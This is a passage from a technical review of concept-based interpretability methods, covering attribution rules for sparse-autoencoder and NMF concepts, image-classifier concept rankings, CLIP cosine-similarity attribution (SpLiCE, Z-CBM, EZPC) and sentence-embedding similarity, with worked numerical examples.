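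*SCALAR* (2025) uses integrated gradients to measure how strongly the concepts of one SAE influence those of another SAE later in a small language model. The signal is the coefficient of a later concept. To compute it, the method decodes the earlier coefficients into an activation, runs the model up to the later point and encodes the result with the second SAE. The baseline is zero, and the global score is the root mean square over 576 samples. Different samples gave nearly identical scores, so the sampling seems reliable.

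A greater concern is that *SCALAR* approximates the integral with only five points. In the example of the unit that needs both fur and snow, points at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the way would miss the active stretch and give both concepts a score of zero. SAE encoders have similar thresholds. Comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the signal would reveal such errors.

When an SAE has thousands of concepts, gradients take much less computation than occlusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using large first-order scores to choose which concepts to test, then removing those concepts or swapping in their values from another input. With a zero baseline, occlusion is also practical for sparse codes, because a concept with a coefficient of zero has an occlusion score of zero. If eight concepts are active, occlusion needs only nine runs of g.

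*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reverses the usual order of extracting concepts and then scoring them. It first measures how much each hidden unit contributes to the output, then trains an SAE on these contributions instead of the activations, so the concepts are patterns of influence from the start. According to the paper, gradient × activation tends to be noisy when evaluated only at the input itself.

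The rules can disagree on real models as well as in small examples. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) used six rules to score both the original units and the SAE concepts in the last layer of ModernBERT, a language model they had trained to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The rules were ablation (another name for occlusion), gradient × activation, integrated gradients, two relatives of integrated gradients (conductance and gradient SHAP), and the activation itself. Because the rules disagreed so much, they trained another network to produce a single explanation close to a weighted average of all six.

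Stability was measured by how much the explanations changed when the input changed slightly, with lower scores meaning greater stability. For patients with Alzheimer's disease, gradient × activation scored about 5.6 with or without the SAE, so the SAE alone did not make this rule more stable. The trained network scored 5.05 without the SAE and 1.62 with it. But the network was trained directly for stability, so the lower score does not show that its explanations are more accurate. Averaging the rules mixes different quantities. For example, the activation measures how much of a concept is present and contains no information about g.

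## Ranking concepts for an image classifier

Lemons are one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and in the 2023 framework Fel and colleagues use them to show what a concept ranking can reveal about a classifier. The procedure combines the parts described so far:

1. Run many images of the class through a ResNet50 and collect the penultimate activations.
2. Apply NMF to the activations to obtain the concept vectors and each image's concept coefficients.
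3. Apply integrated gradients to the class's logit, with a baseline of zero, to obtain each image's importance scores.
4. For each concept, find the image crops with the largest coefficient and look at them to see what the concept might be.

At this layer, the third step gives each concept's contribution to the logit, u_i(v_i·w). The crops in the fourth step depend only on the coefficient, so a concept can have striking crops and still contribute little to the logit.

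The researchers describe four concepts for lemons: the texture of the peel, the shape of a wedge, a pile of round, yellow objects, and green objects hanging on a tree.

### Prevalence and reliability

Each image now has its own ranking. Fel and colleagues summarise the rankings for the whole class with two measures. The prevalence of a concept is how often it has the highest importance score. Its reliability is the classifier's accuracy on the images where it has the highest score.

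Peel texture has the highest score in about 90% of the lemon samples. The concept of a pile of round, yellow objects has a reliability of 40%, so the classifier is wrong more often than right when this concept scores highest. The three concepts other than peel score highest in the remaining 10% of the samples, so the 40% comes from a small part of the class.

Low reliability also doesn't prove that the concept causes the errors. Pictures of piled fruit may be hard to classify for other reasons, such as each fruit being small or several kinds being mixed together. Testing the concept itself would require removing it from those images and checking whether the predictions improve.

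Both measures depend only on the top-ranked concept in each image. A concept that ranks second in every image has a prevalence of zero and no reliability value, even if it adds almost as much to the logit as the top concept. The average scores discussed earlier would reveal such a concept, so it makes sense to report them as well.

### Grouping images by the reasons for their classification

An image's k importance scores form a vector, and images with similar vectors get their logits from similar concepts. Fel and colleagues plot the images in two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to place similar vectors close together, and colour each image by its most important concept. They call the result a strategic cluster graph.

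Grouping the images by their activations would give a different map. Take the fur and snow example, where one unit of fur adds 1 to the St Bernard logit and one unit of snow adds 0.2. Compare a photograph that has two units of fur and one of snow with two others:

| Change to the photograph | Distance between activations | Distance between importance vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the unit of snow | 1 | 0.2 |
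| Remove one unit of fur | 1 | 1 |

Both altered photographs are equally far from the original if we measure distance by activation. If we use importance instead, the photograph without snow is five times closer than the other, because snow hardly affects this logit.

The map also helps explain mistakes. The classifier mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel texture, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape. For the class "espresso", the coffee in the cup is the main concept, but the classification of some images depends mostly on the cup's handle. Fel and colleagues published maps for every ImageNet class on the Lens website. They support the method with examples like these and do not measure how well the clusters separate different kinds of error.

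### What image crops can and cannot show

The names "peel texture" and "wedge shape" are people's interpretations of a few crops. A crop of lemon peel is yellow, dimpled and slightly curved, and the coefficient does not show which of these properties the concept responds to. Comparing the lemon with the orange gives a clue, since they share a texture but not a colour. The crops with the largest coefficients are also extreme cases, and the concept may respond to something else in the many images where its coefficient is moderate.

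Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, make the same objection to showing the images that activate a concept most. They instead train a small network that converts concept coefficients into the input of an existing image generator, so that a user can raise or lower one coefficient and see how the image changes. For one concept, the changes suggested "yellow-coloured head", which was hard to recognise in images that an older method had optimised to activate the concept.

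This is closer to an experiment than a row of image crops is. But the generator may also change things that usually appear with the concept. And the method trains a new classifier that predicts from its concepts, so it does not directly explain an existing one.

### FaCT: a classifier that computes with its concepts

The concepts in a post-hoc explanation leave a residual they don't cover, and whenever g is non-linear, their importance scores depend on the choice of scoring rule. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by changing the classifier.

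The model consists of B-cos layers, which add no constants. Each layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, then scales each result according to how well x lines up with the corresponding weights. For a given input, this equals multiplying x by a single matrix W̃(x). A sequence of layers also reduces to one matrix, which differs from image to image.

The researchers insert a sparse autoencoder, also without constants, between two layers. The later layers receive only the rebuilt activation, so no residual can reach the output. The logit of a class is then exactly

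logit = contribution of concept 1 + … + contribution of concept k,

where each contribution is the concept's coefficient times its weight for that image, added up over all positions. The same reasoning splits each coefficient into contributions from individual pixels.

The lack of constants is essential for the gradient × coefficient scores to sum to the output. For the earlier unit max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 2.5), the constant made their sum 2.5 too high.

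Even when concept contributions sum exactly to the output, they do not show what would happen if a concept were absent. Suppose two concept vectors lie along the axes and have coefficients of 2 and 1, and a B-cos unit has the weights (1, 0). The unit multiplies the weighted sum, 2, by the cosine similarity between its weights and the input, 0.89, which gives 1.79. The first concept contributes all of this, but removing the second would align the input with the weights and raise the output to 2.

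Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built versions of FaCT from two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts each. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. This is a small loss for someone choosing a new model, but FaCT cannot explain an ordinary ResNet50 already in use.

A consistency score measures whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. It compares DINOv2's features for the regions that activate the concept, then subtracts the similarity that a random concept would have. That similarity is about 0.40 when all the images come from one class and almost zero when they come from the whole dataset, so without the subtraction, class-specific concepts would look consistent merely because their images resemble each other. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for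 single channels of a B-cos network.

Volunteers in a 38-person study also found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than single channels. The study did not include NMF concepts, which would have been a harder comparison. Highlighting the responsible pixels raised ratings for concepts that people had rated 2.5 out of 5 or lower from the images alone, by about half a point in early layers. Some of this gain may be statistical, because items selected for low ratings tend to score higher when other people rate them.

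The shared concepts are most useful for errors that involve two classes. For example, FaCT classified a picture of basketball as volleyball. Concepts for a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs contributed to both logits, while one other concept contributed only to volleyball and another only to basketball. On the same picture, CRAFT produced separate concepts for each class. Two of these appear to show the same floor, but nothing connects them.

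FaCT's rankings have a problem in early layers, where a few concepts are active in every image. The researchers think these concepts represent an average activation that the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. Deleting them sharply reduces accuracy, so they are important to the model, but they do little to explain why one image differs from another.

### Starting from the names

People or software must name FaCT's concepts afterwards. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* presents Language-Anchored Decomposition, which starts with the names and works on an unchanged classifier. For each class, the language model GPT-4o-mini proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. To locate each phrase, the method makes copies of an image, each with a small red circle at a different position, and uses CLIP to measure how well each copy matches the phrase.

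These similarities form a matrix S, with one row for each position and one column for each phrase. The method uses S as the concept coefficients and learns only the concept vectors, by minimising

‖A − SV^T‖² with V ≥ 0.

Unlike ordinary NMF, this problem is convex, so any solution the algorithm converges to has the smallest possible error. For a new image, the method no longer needs CLIP and finds the coefficients by non-negative least squares, as CRAFT does.

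The researchers tested the method on a ResNet34 and 500 ImageNet classes. Insertion measures how well the top concepts restore the prediction, and deletion measures how much the prediction suffers without them. Higher is better for both:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| The same without fixed coefficients | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
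| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

The researchers conclude from the first two rows that the phrases change which vectors the method finds, as well as labeling the concepts. This seems right, but the size of the gap may be misleading. The version without fixed coefficients is plain NMF on individual positions, which is much like ICE and scores about the same. CRAFT, which averages over positions first, reaches 0.808 without any phrases.

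High scores also don't show that the names are correct, because insertion and deletion only test whether the vectors matter to the classifier. Every phrase receives a vector, including "cold blooded" for a crocodile, which a photo can't show. The percentage that the method displays beside each concept is the concept's share of the reconstruction, not of the logit.

Results on medical images varied. On photographs of the retina, the method had the highest deletion score, 0.954, against 0.863 for FACE. On pictures of skin lesions, it again scored highest, but only 0.418. Its concepts mostly marked the edge of the lesion and the surrounding skin, whereas the classifier seems to depend on the texture inside the lesion.

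### Learning concepts from contributions

Language-Anchored Decomposition and NMF reconstruct activations, including parts that have no effect on the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* avoids this by starting from contributions.

The researchers ran 50,000 ImageNet images through a ResNet50. For each image, they used integrated gradients with ten steps to calculate how much every hidden unit contributed to the highest logit. They summed the contributions within each channel, kept the positive ones and trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild them. Each dictionary vector, called a mode, is a group of channels that tend to support the output together. Since the contributions are in units of the logit, a mode's coefficient times the sum of its entries equals the support it accounts for.

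The modes matched ImageNet classes more closely than modes learned from activations, especially in the middle layers. The researchers stress that the autoencoder never saw the class labels, but the contributions already depend on the class the network predicts. In the husky example, the activation (2.6, 0.8) gives the contributions (2.08, 0.4) to the husky logit but (2.6, −0.4) to the St Bernard logit. The contributions for images with the same predicted class therefore share a pattern before they reach the autoencoder, so some of the match with classes is expected.

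Removing channels is a better test. For "black widow", the researchers took the two modes that best matched the class and removed the 2% of channels with the most weight in those modes. Accuracy on black widows fell greatly, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they kept only those channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, modes learned from contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than those learned from activations.

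Because these modes drop negative contributions, they show what supports a prediction but not what counts against it, such as the −0.4 in the St Bernard example.

### Where a concept is active and what activates it

Many of these results depend on convolutional networks, in which an activation at one position mostly reflects the nearby part of the image. In vision transformers, attention passes information between all patches. Contribution decomposition still worked better than activations on a vision transformer, but removing channels was less effective than in the ResNet50.

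Language-Anchored Decomposition worked less well. On a vision transformer, it preserved 98% of the predictions, but its deletion score was 0.02. This score is hard to interpret because the classifier computes its prediction from a separate vector, the class token, which the test did not change. But the concept maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" marked the rocks and water around a crocodile.

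A concept with such a map may still be meaningful. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, show that the patch where a concept is most active can differ from the patches that make it active. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of CLIP's vision transformer. A concept they call "despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor in the background. A heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture activated it, but only when a frowning face was also present.

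To find such causes, the researchers treated the concept's coefficient as the signal and attributed it to the patches of the input image. They tested the result by adding the patches back to a blank image in order of their attribution scores. The coefficient recovered faster than when they added the patches in order of the concept's activation. Attribution helped slightly even for concepts that were active in the expected place.

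Han and colleagues also examined the first 100 concepts in each layer by hand. Concepts whose active patches differed from their causes were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and the figure comes from a single model. It still suggests that naming concepts from their most active patches usually works, but fails often enough in late layers that the names there need checking.

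The importance score depends on how g responds to the coefficient, not on what in the image produced it, so giving a concept the wrong name does not make its score wrong. For example, a ranking could list "despair" as "floor" but give it the correct score.

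## Cosine similarity between an image and a sentence

The signals for lemons and huskies were class logits, which exist only for the classes a classifier has learned. CLIP can compare an image with any text rather than a fixed list of classes, so the signal can measure how well a photograph matches the sentence "a snowy field".

### How CLIP classifies images

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents CLIP, which consists of two networks trained together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a text into a vector with the same number of entries. These vectors are called embeddings, and the image's embedding takes the place of the activation a. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the inner product of an image embedding and a text embedding equals the cosine of the angle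 between them.

The training data were 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts. Each training step took 32,768 image-text pairs, raised the cosine similarity of the real pairs, and lowered that of the more than one billion wrong pairings.

To classify a photograph, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a husky", and picks the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity with the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP matched the original ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the 1.28 million images ResNet50 was trained on.

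Small differences between cosines matter. Before the softmax, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned factor of up to 100. With a factor of 100, a class whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

CLIP uses the text embedding of a class as an ordinary classifier uses the weight vector w, but it also divides by the length of the image embedding, which complicates the concept scores.

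### A signal that ignores scale

Let t be the embedding of one fixed sentence, with length one. If the concept basis lies in the embedding itself, the signal is

g(u) = cos(uV^T, t) = (uV^T · t) / ‖uV^T‖.

Multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number s multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by s, so g(su) = g(u). For example, a picture with four units of fur and two of snow has the same cosine as one with two units of fur and one of snow.

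Since g does not change as s grows, its derivative with respect to s is zero. At s = 1, the chain rule gives

u₁ ∂g/∂u₁ + … + u_k ∂g/∂u_k = 0.

The terms of this sum are the gradient × coefficient scores. They add up to the logit if the logit has no constant term, but for a cosine they add up to zero for any image and sentence.

Integrated gradients fails with a baseline of zero. The zero vector has no direction, so its cosine with the sentence is undefined. The cosine is constant on the rest of the line from zero to the image vector u, but the gradient at αu is 1/α times the gradient at u, because the same small step turns a short vector more than a long one. The integral of 1/α from 0 to 1 is infinite, so all scores diverge except those that are zero.

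In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) ran into the same undefined point in models that compare two texts. They replaced the cosine with the plain inner product, but had to fine-tune the models to make this work.

A separate objection, made in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), is that integrated gradients are inapplicable to models like CLIP because the similarity arises from interactions between features of both inputs. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) accounts for these interactions by splitting the score over pairs of image and caption features. When the sentence is fixed, however, g depends only on the image, so only the scale problem remains.

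### Three answers for one photograph

In the example of the husky in the snow, the embedding before normalisation is (2.6, 0.8), with two units of fur and one of snow. Suppose "a snowy field" has the embedding t = (0, 1). The length of the husky's embedding is 2.72, so the cosine is 0.8 / 2.72 = 0.294. Three ways of scoring the concepts give three different results:

| Score | Fur | Snow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
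| Share of the inner product, length held fixed | 0 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| Gradient × coefficient | −0.207 | 0.207 | 0 |
| Occlusion, length recomputed | −0.506 | 0.294 | −0.212 |

The first row divides the numerator among the concepts and treats the length ‖a‖ as a constant, so concept i scores u_i(v_i·t) / ‖a‖. These scores show how much each concept contributes to the cosine of 0.294. Fur contributes nothing because its vector is perpendicular to the sentence vector.

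Gradient × coefficient shows which way the cosine would move if the photograph had slightly more of a concept. One per cent more fur would lower the cosine by about 0.002, because CLIP fixes the total length of the embedding and more fur leaves less of it for snow. The drop does not mean that fur contradicts snow. When only two concepts are active, their scores are always equal and opposite, so they tie when ranked by absolute value.

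Occlusion computes the cosine after removing a concept from the embedding. Removing fur would leave the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and raise the cosine from 0.294 to 0.8, while removing snow would lower the cosine to zero.

The relation between the first two rows is easiest to see in the formula for the gradient. With a = uV^T,

u_i ∂g/∂u_i = (u_i / ‖a‖) × (v_i·t − g × v_i·a / ‖a‖).

The first part is the concept's share with the length held fixed, and the second subtracts the concept's effect on the length. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe et al., 2025) derives a formula of this kind for sparse autoencoder concepts in CLIP, with an additional factor for LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The zero total includes contributions from the autoencoder's constant vector and residual, so the concepts' scores alone may not add up to zero.

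Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved a closely related result for LayerNorm in *XAI for Transformers*. When gradient × input scores pass back through LayerNorm, their sum falls almost to zero. To fix this, they propose treating the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. Applying this to a cosine gives the first row of the table.

### Which score to use

Holding the length fixed is a sound choice for zero-shot classification, because all classes share the same image embedding and its length cannot affect which class scores highest. Suppose the rival sentence is "a furry dog", with the embedding (1, 0) and a cosine of 0.956. The dog's cosine is higher by 0.662, to which fur contributes 0.735 and snow −0.074. Removing the fur would change this difference to −0.074 with the old length and −0.2 with the new one, so the snowy field would score higher in both cases.

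Length affects the ranking when we search a photo collection for "a snowy field", because each photograph's embedding has its own length. The husky photograph ranks low because of its fur, but the fixed-length score gives fur an importance of zero. Occlusion or gradient × coefficient reveals the fur's effect.

Integrated gradients can start from a typical image instead of zero, where the cosine is undefined. The average picture from the earlier baseline example, with 2 units of fur and 0.2 of snow, has a cosine of 0.075 with the sentence. The husky photograph has the same amount of fur, so the method attributes the whole 0.219 difference in cosine between the two images to snow. Using an autoencoder with a constant vector also avoids the problem at zero.

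The failure is easy to overlook because any finite number of points gives finite scores. With 30 evenly spaced points, ending at the image, integrated gradients from zero gives −0.83 for fur and 0.83 for snow. With 300 points, it gives −1.30 and 1.30. The ranking matches that of gradient × coefficient, but the size of the scores depends on the number of points.

Dreyer and colleagues use gradient × coefficient to look for concepts that CLIP should not rely on. They trained autoencoders with 30,000 concepts, 64 of them active per image, on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, then searched for concepts with a high score for a text but a weak match between the concept's example images and the expected labels. They found hundreds of surprising concepts, many related to words with several meanings, compound nouns or writing in the image. A second check flags a concept when its score is more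 than three standard deviations above its average on a reference set. Both checks need a score for each image, because the cosine between the snow concept's vector and the text alone would be 0.8 even for a photograph without snow.

### SpLiCE: concepts from a vocabulary

Because CLIP embeds texts and images in one space, the embedding of a phrase can serve as a concept vector, with the phrase as its name. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions as its concept vocabulary, after removing near-duplicates. The vocabulary does not depend on the task.

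In the shared space, two random images have an average cosine of about 0.3, as do two random texts, but a random image and a random text have a cosine near zero. Researchers describe the images and texts as lying in two separate cones, a problem known as the modality gap. SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept embedding, then scales the results to length one.

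For each centred image embedding z, SpLiCE finds the non-negative coefficients that minimise

‖z − uV^T‖² + 2λ(u₁ + … + u_k).

The second term penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero. In the main experiments, 5 to 20 concepts have nonzero coefficients for each image. Since scale does not affect the cosine, SpLiCE can rescale the rebuilt vector back to length one. It then adds the average image embedding and normalises again.

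The penalty also changes the proportions of the concepts. If we scale the husky's embedding to length one and skip the centring, the coefficients without a penalty are 0.735 for fur and 0.368 for snow. With λ = 0.25, they fall to 0.579 and 0.211. Both fall by the same amount, so the smaller coefficient shrinks by a larger proportion. The cosine with "a snowy field" drops from 0.294 to 0.233, and rescaling the vector afterwards cannot reverse that drop.

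SpLiCE ranks an image's concepts by their coefficients, so fur comes first for the husky even if the question is about snow. Ranking concepts by their influence on a cosine similarity requires one of the scores above.

Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and tested whether the combined image's CLIP embedding was a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. For ImageNet pictures, the best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. But the cosine similarity between this weighted sum and the combined image's embedding was only 0.76, so addition is a rough approximation.

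With 20 to 35 concepts per image, zero-shot accuracy fell from CLIP's 0.67 to 0.66 on the scene dataset SUN397, from 0.90 to 0.86 on the object dataset Caltech101, and from 0.92 to 0.83 on VOC2007. Yet the rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from a vocabulary of random vectors. The researchers believe the missing part is noise without meaning, such as camera angle or lighting. Good accuracy fits this view, but it shows only that the order of the classes is preserved. The missing part may still affect the cosine similarity between the image and a sentence that describes something the vocabulary lacks.

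Vocabularies can have gaps. For example, ImageNet contains many animals that one or two words cannot describe, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably but made the explanations less useful, because the concept "red-breasted merganser" is then a reason for predicting the class of the same name.

To test whether a concept affects how CLIP compares images with text, researchers set the coefficients for glasses to zero in photographs of celebrities, rebuilt the embeddings and classified them again. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, so the concept carries information about glasses. The edit had little effect on gender classification, where accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.96.

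### Z-CBM: a larger vocabulary

*Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) extends the same idea to about five million phrases from image captions. Its method, Z-CBM, retrieves the 2,048 phrases with the highest cosine similarity to the image. It then finds sparse coefficients that rebuild the image's embedding from these phrases, and compares the rebuilt embedding with the class names. Coefficients can be negative, so for a West Highland white terrier the largest entry was "NOT maltese dog terrier", followed by "beige blanket coat".

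Z-CBM classified 62.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 61.9% for the CLIP model it was built on. With a vocabulary of 4,000 phrases, its accuracy was only 59.2%. The researchers suggest that Z-CBM can outperform CLIP because rebuilding an image from text vectors reduces the modality gap. But the higher accuracy also means that the reconstruction and CLIP classify some images differently, so the reconstruction doesn't fully explain CLIP's decisions.

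### EZPC: one product per concept

SpLiCE and Z-CBM solve an optimisation problem for every image. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) introduced EZPC, which instead learns a single matrix A and uses it for all images and classes. Each of the m columns of A is a concept vector. For an image embedding x and a class embedding t, both of unit length, EZPC computes xA and tA, which each contain one number per concept. The paper calls these numbers concept activations, but they are inner products with the concept vectors, not concept coefficients.

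The score of the class is the inner product of the two lists:

score = (xA)₁(tA)₁ + … + (xA)_m(tA)_m.

Each product is the importance score of one concept. It is large when both the image and the class name match the concept, but two negative numbers also give a positive product.

The columns of A start as the CLIP embeddings of phrases that GPT-3 wrote for the classes (4,751 phrases for ImageNet). Training then balances a matching loss, which keeps each column close to its phrase's embedding, against a reconstruction loss, which keeps EZPC's scores close to CLIP's.

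Without training, EZPC recognised only 1.3% of the images from the classes meant for training in ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, and none from the other classes. The average cosine between the phrases' embeddings is 0.69, so the scores may mostly reflect what all phrases have in common. But the trained vectors have an even higher average cosine, 0.75. Perhaps training turns the shared direction so that it adds about the same amount to every class's score and no longer affects which class is chosen.

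The main comparison used 80% of the classes for training and tested the methods on all classes together. The results are harmonic means of the accuracy on seen and unseen classes, which are low if either accuracy is low:

| Method | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Bird species | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.693 | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.362 |
| EZPC | 0.682 | 0.481 | 0.465 | 0.352 |
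| Z-CBM | 0.585 | 0.462 | 0.189 | 0.357 |
| SpLiCE | 0.389 | 0.300 | 0.070 | 0.282 |

EZPC stays close to CLIP except on the full ImageNet. It adds about 0.1 milliseconds per image to CLIP's 5.8, while SpLiCE takes 339 milliseconds and Z-CBM takes 542.

The gap to the other two methods probably overstates EZPC's advantage. EZPC was trained on these datasets to imitate CLIP, while SpLiCE and Z-CBM were not. Ozdemir and colleagues also ran both methods with default settings on a ResNet50 version of CLIP. The main experiments in the SpLiCE and Z-CBM papers used a vision transformer, and both methods came much closer to CLIP in those experiments. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also notes that SpLiCE is primarily an interpretation method, not a classifier.

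### Is EZPC faithful by construction?

Ozdemir and colleagues call EZPC's explanations faithful by construction because the products add up exactly to the score that decides the prediction. This is true of EZPC's own score, which is xAAᵀtᵀ in matrix form. CLIP's score is xtᵀ, and the two are equal for all images and texts only if AAᵀ is the identity matrix.

With the fur and snow vectors as the columns of A, for example, the products for the husky and "a snowy field" are 0 for fur and 0.647 for snow. Their sum is more than twice CLIP's cosine of 0.294. EZPC can still choose the same class as CLIP when their scores differ. In the supplement to *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, the two chose the same class for 92.9% of images on ImageNet-100, but for only 72.4% on the full ImageNet. For more than a quarter of the full ImageNet's images, then, EZPC explains a prediction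 that CLIP did not make, so the explanation does not apply to CLIP. The researchers attribute the lower figure to greater ambiguity between the classes.

Even if a user discards the images on which the two disagree, many sets of concepts give the same scores. For any m × m rotation matrix R, AR gives the same scores as A, because (AR)(AR)ᵀ = AAᵀ, but the products change. For example, with the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) as concepts, the husky's cosine of 0.294 splits into 0 and 0.294. If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, it splits into 0.625 and −0.331. The products add up exactly to the cosine in both cases, so an exact sum cannot show that CLIP uses the named concepts.

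Only the matching loss keeps the vectors close to the phrases that name them, but it lowers accuracy. Training with the reconstruction loss alone gives a harmonic mean of 0.693 on ImageNet-100, the same as CLIP, but the vectors drift away from their phrases. When the researchers gave the reconstruction loss 100 times its usual weight, unrelated concepts appeared among the top ten.

With the usual weight, a learned vector has an average cosine of 0.65 with its own phrase, while two different phrases have an average cosine of 0.69. The 0.65 figure is therefore weak support for the names, although the supplement presents it as evidence that the concepts keep their meaning. A shift common to all the vectors could lower the 0.65 figure without mixing up the concepts. Image searches give better evidence, because the best matches for "large wings" were pictures of birds and those for "large buildings"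 showed architecture.

The researchers also removed concepts from 5,000 ImageNet-100 predictions. Removing the ten with the largest products changed the predicted class in 16.9% of cases, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. This confirms that the ranking describes EZPC. The researchers conclude that CLIP uses these concepts to make its decisions, but the test doesn't show this, because it subtracts the products from EZPC's own sum and, unlike the SpLiCE experiment with glasses, never runs CLIP on an altered embedding. By definition, the score falls by the total of the removed products, and the largest products affect a sum more than random ones.

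A list of ten concepts also covers little of what goes into a prediction, since removing those concepts left 83.1% of the predictions unchanged. On average, 490 concepts per image had a product above 0.01, so their products add up to at least 4.9. The ten largest products added up to about 0.23, less than 5% of that, although much of the larger total may be common to all classes.

Near-synonyms are part of the reason. For one picture of a pickup truck, the top ten included "cars", "car", "a vehicle", "motor vehicle" and "motorized vehicle", all with products between 0.027 and 0.031. Other entries name things associated with a class but absent from the picture, such as "a hammock" for an image of the sea.

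## Similarity between two sentences

With CLIP, an analyst can hold the sentence fixed and break down only the image into concepts. When both inputs are texts, either one may be the reason the similarity is high or low, so it makes sense to describe both with the same concept basis. The similarity then depends on pairs of concepts, one from each text, which makes it harder to give each concept a single score.

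### Sentence embeddings and search

A sentence encoder, like CLIP's text encoder, turns a text into one vector, the sentence embedding. Most encoders compute a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) and then combine these vectors, often by averaging. A Siamese encoder embeds two texts with the same network and scores their similarity by the cosine or inner product of the embeddings.

Search engines use these embeddings for dense retrieval. They embed all documents in advance, embed each query when it arrives, and return the most similar documents. Dense retrieval can find documents that use different words from the query. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, give the example of a query about the "womb" that is answered in a passage about the "uterus". BM25, a standard keyword method, did not rank that passage in its top 1,000 results.

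Two texts' similarity score may reflect shared meaning, a related topic or just overlapping words, as Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, and the score alone does not show which. They also cite an experiment in which most retrieval models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation.

### One similarity, many pairs of concepts

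Suppose two texts have the embeddings a = uV^T + r and a′ = u′V^T + r′, where r and r′ are the residuals. Multiplying out the inner product gives

a·a′ = Σ_i Σ_j u_i u′_j (v_i·v_j) + (uV^T)·r′ + r·(u′V^T) + r·r′.

The double sum has a term for every pair of concepts. The terms with i = j pair a concept with itself, and the others are cross terms between different concepts.

In this example, the fur vector is again (1, 0) and the snow vector is (0.6, 0.8). "A husky runs through the snow" has the coefficients (2, 1), like the husky photograph, and "Snow fell all night" has the coefficients (0, 1). The embeddings are (2.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8), and their inner product is 2.2. Snow paired with snow contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Fur in the husky sentence paired with snow in the other contributes 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2. More than half of the similarity therefore involves fur, although the second sentence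 has a fur coefficient of 0.

Cross terms vanish for all texts only if the concept vectors are perpendicular. One way to do this is to train the encoder to keep different aspects of meaning apart. S3BERT, a model by Opitz and colleagues, reserves a separate block of the embedding's entries for each aspect. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76. The shared concepts raise this score, while the difference in number lowers it. This method requires choosing the aspects in advance and fine-tuning the encoder.

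Cross terms, which pair different concepts, are a real part of the similarity between two texts. If one text activates a concept for "Einstein" and the other a concept for "scientist", the overlap between the two concept vectors may be the main reason the texts are similar. An SAE can also learn near-duplicate vectors, and two texts on the same topic may activate different copies.

The residuals matter more here than in a classifier because their inner product, r·r′, can be large even if neither residual overlaps with any concept vector. The texts are then similar because of something the basis lacks. If an SAE adds a constant vector to every embedding, it also adds that vector's squared length to every inner product.

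### Dividing the cross terms among the concepts

For the inner product of the two sentences, a concept's occlusion score depends on which text loses the concept:

| Score | Fur | Snow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-concept terms only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove from the husky sentence | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Remove from the snow sentence | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
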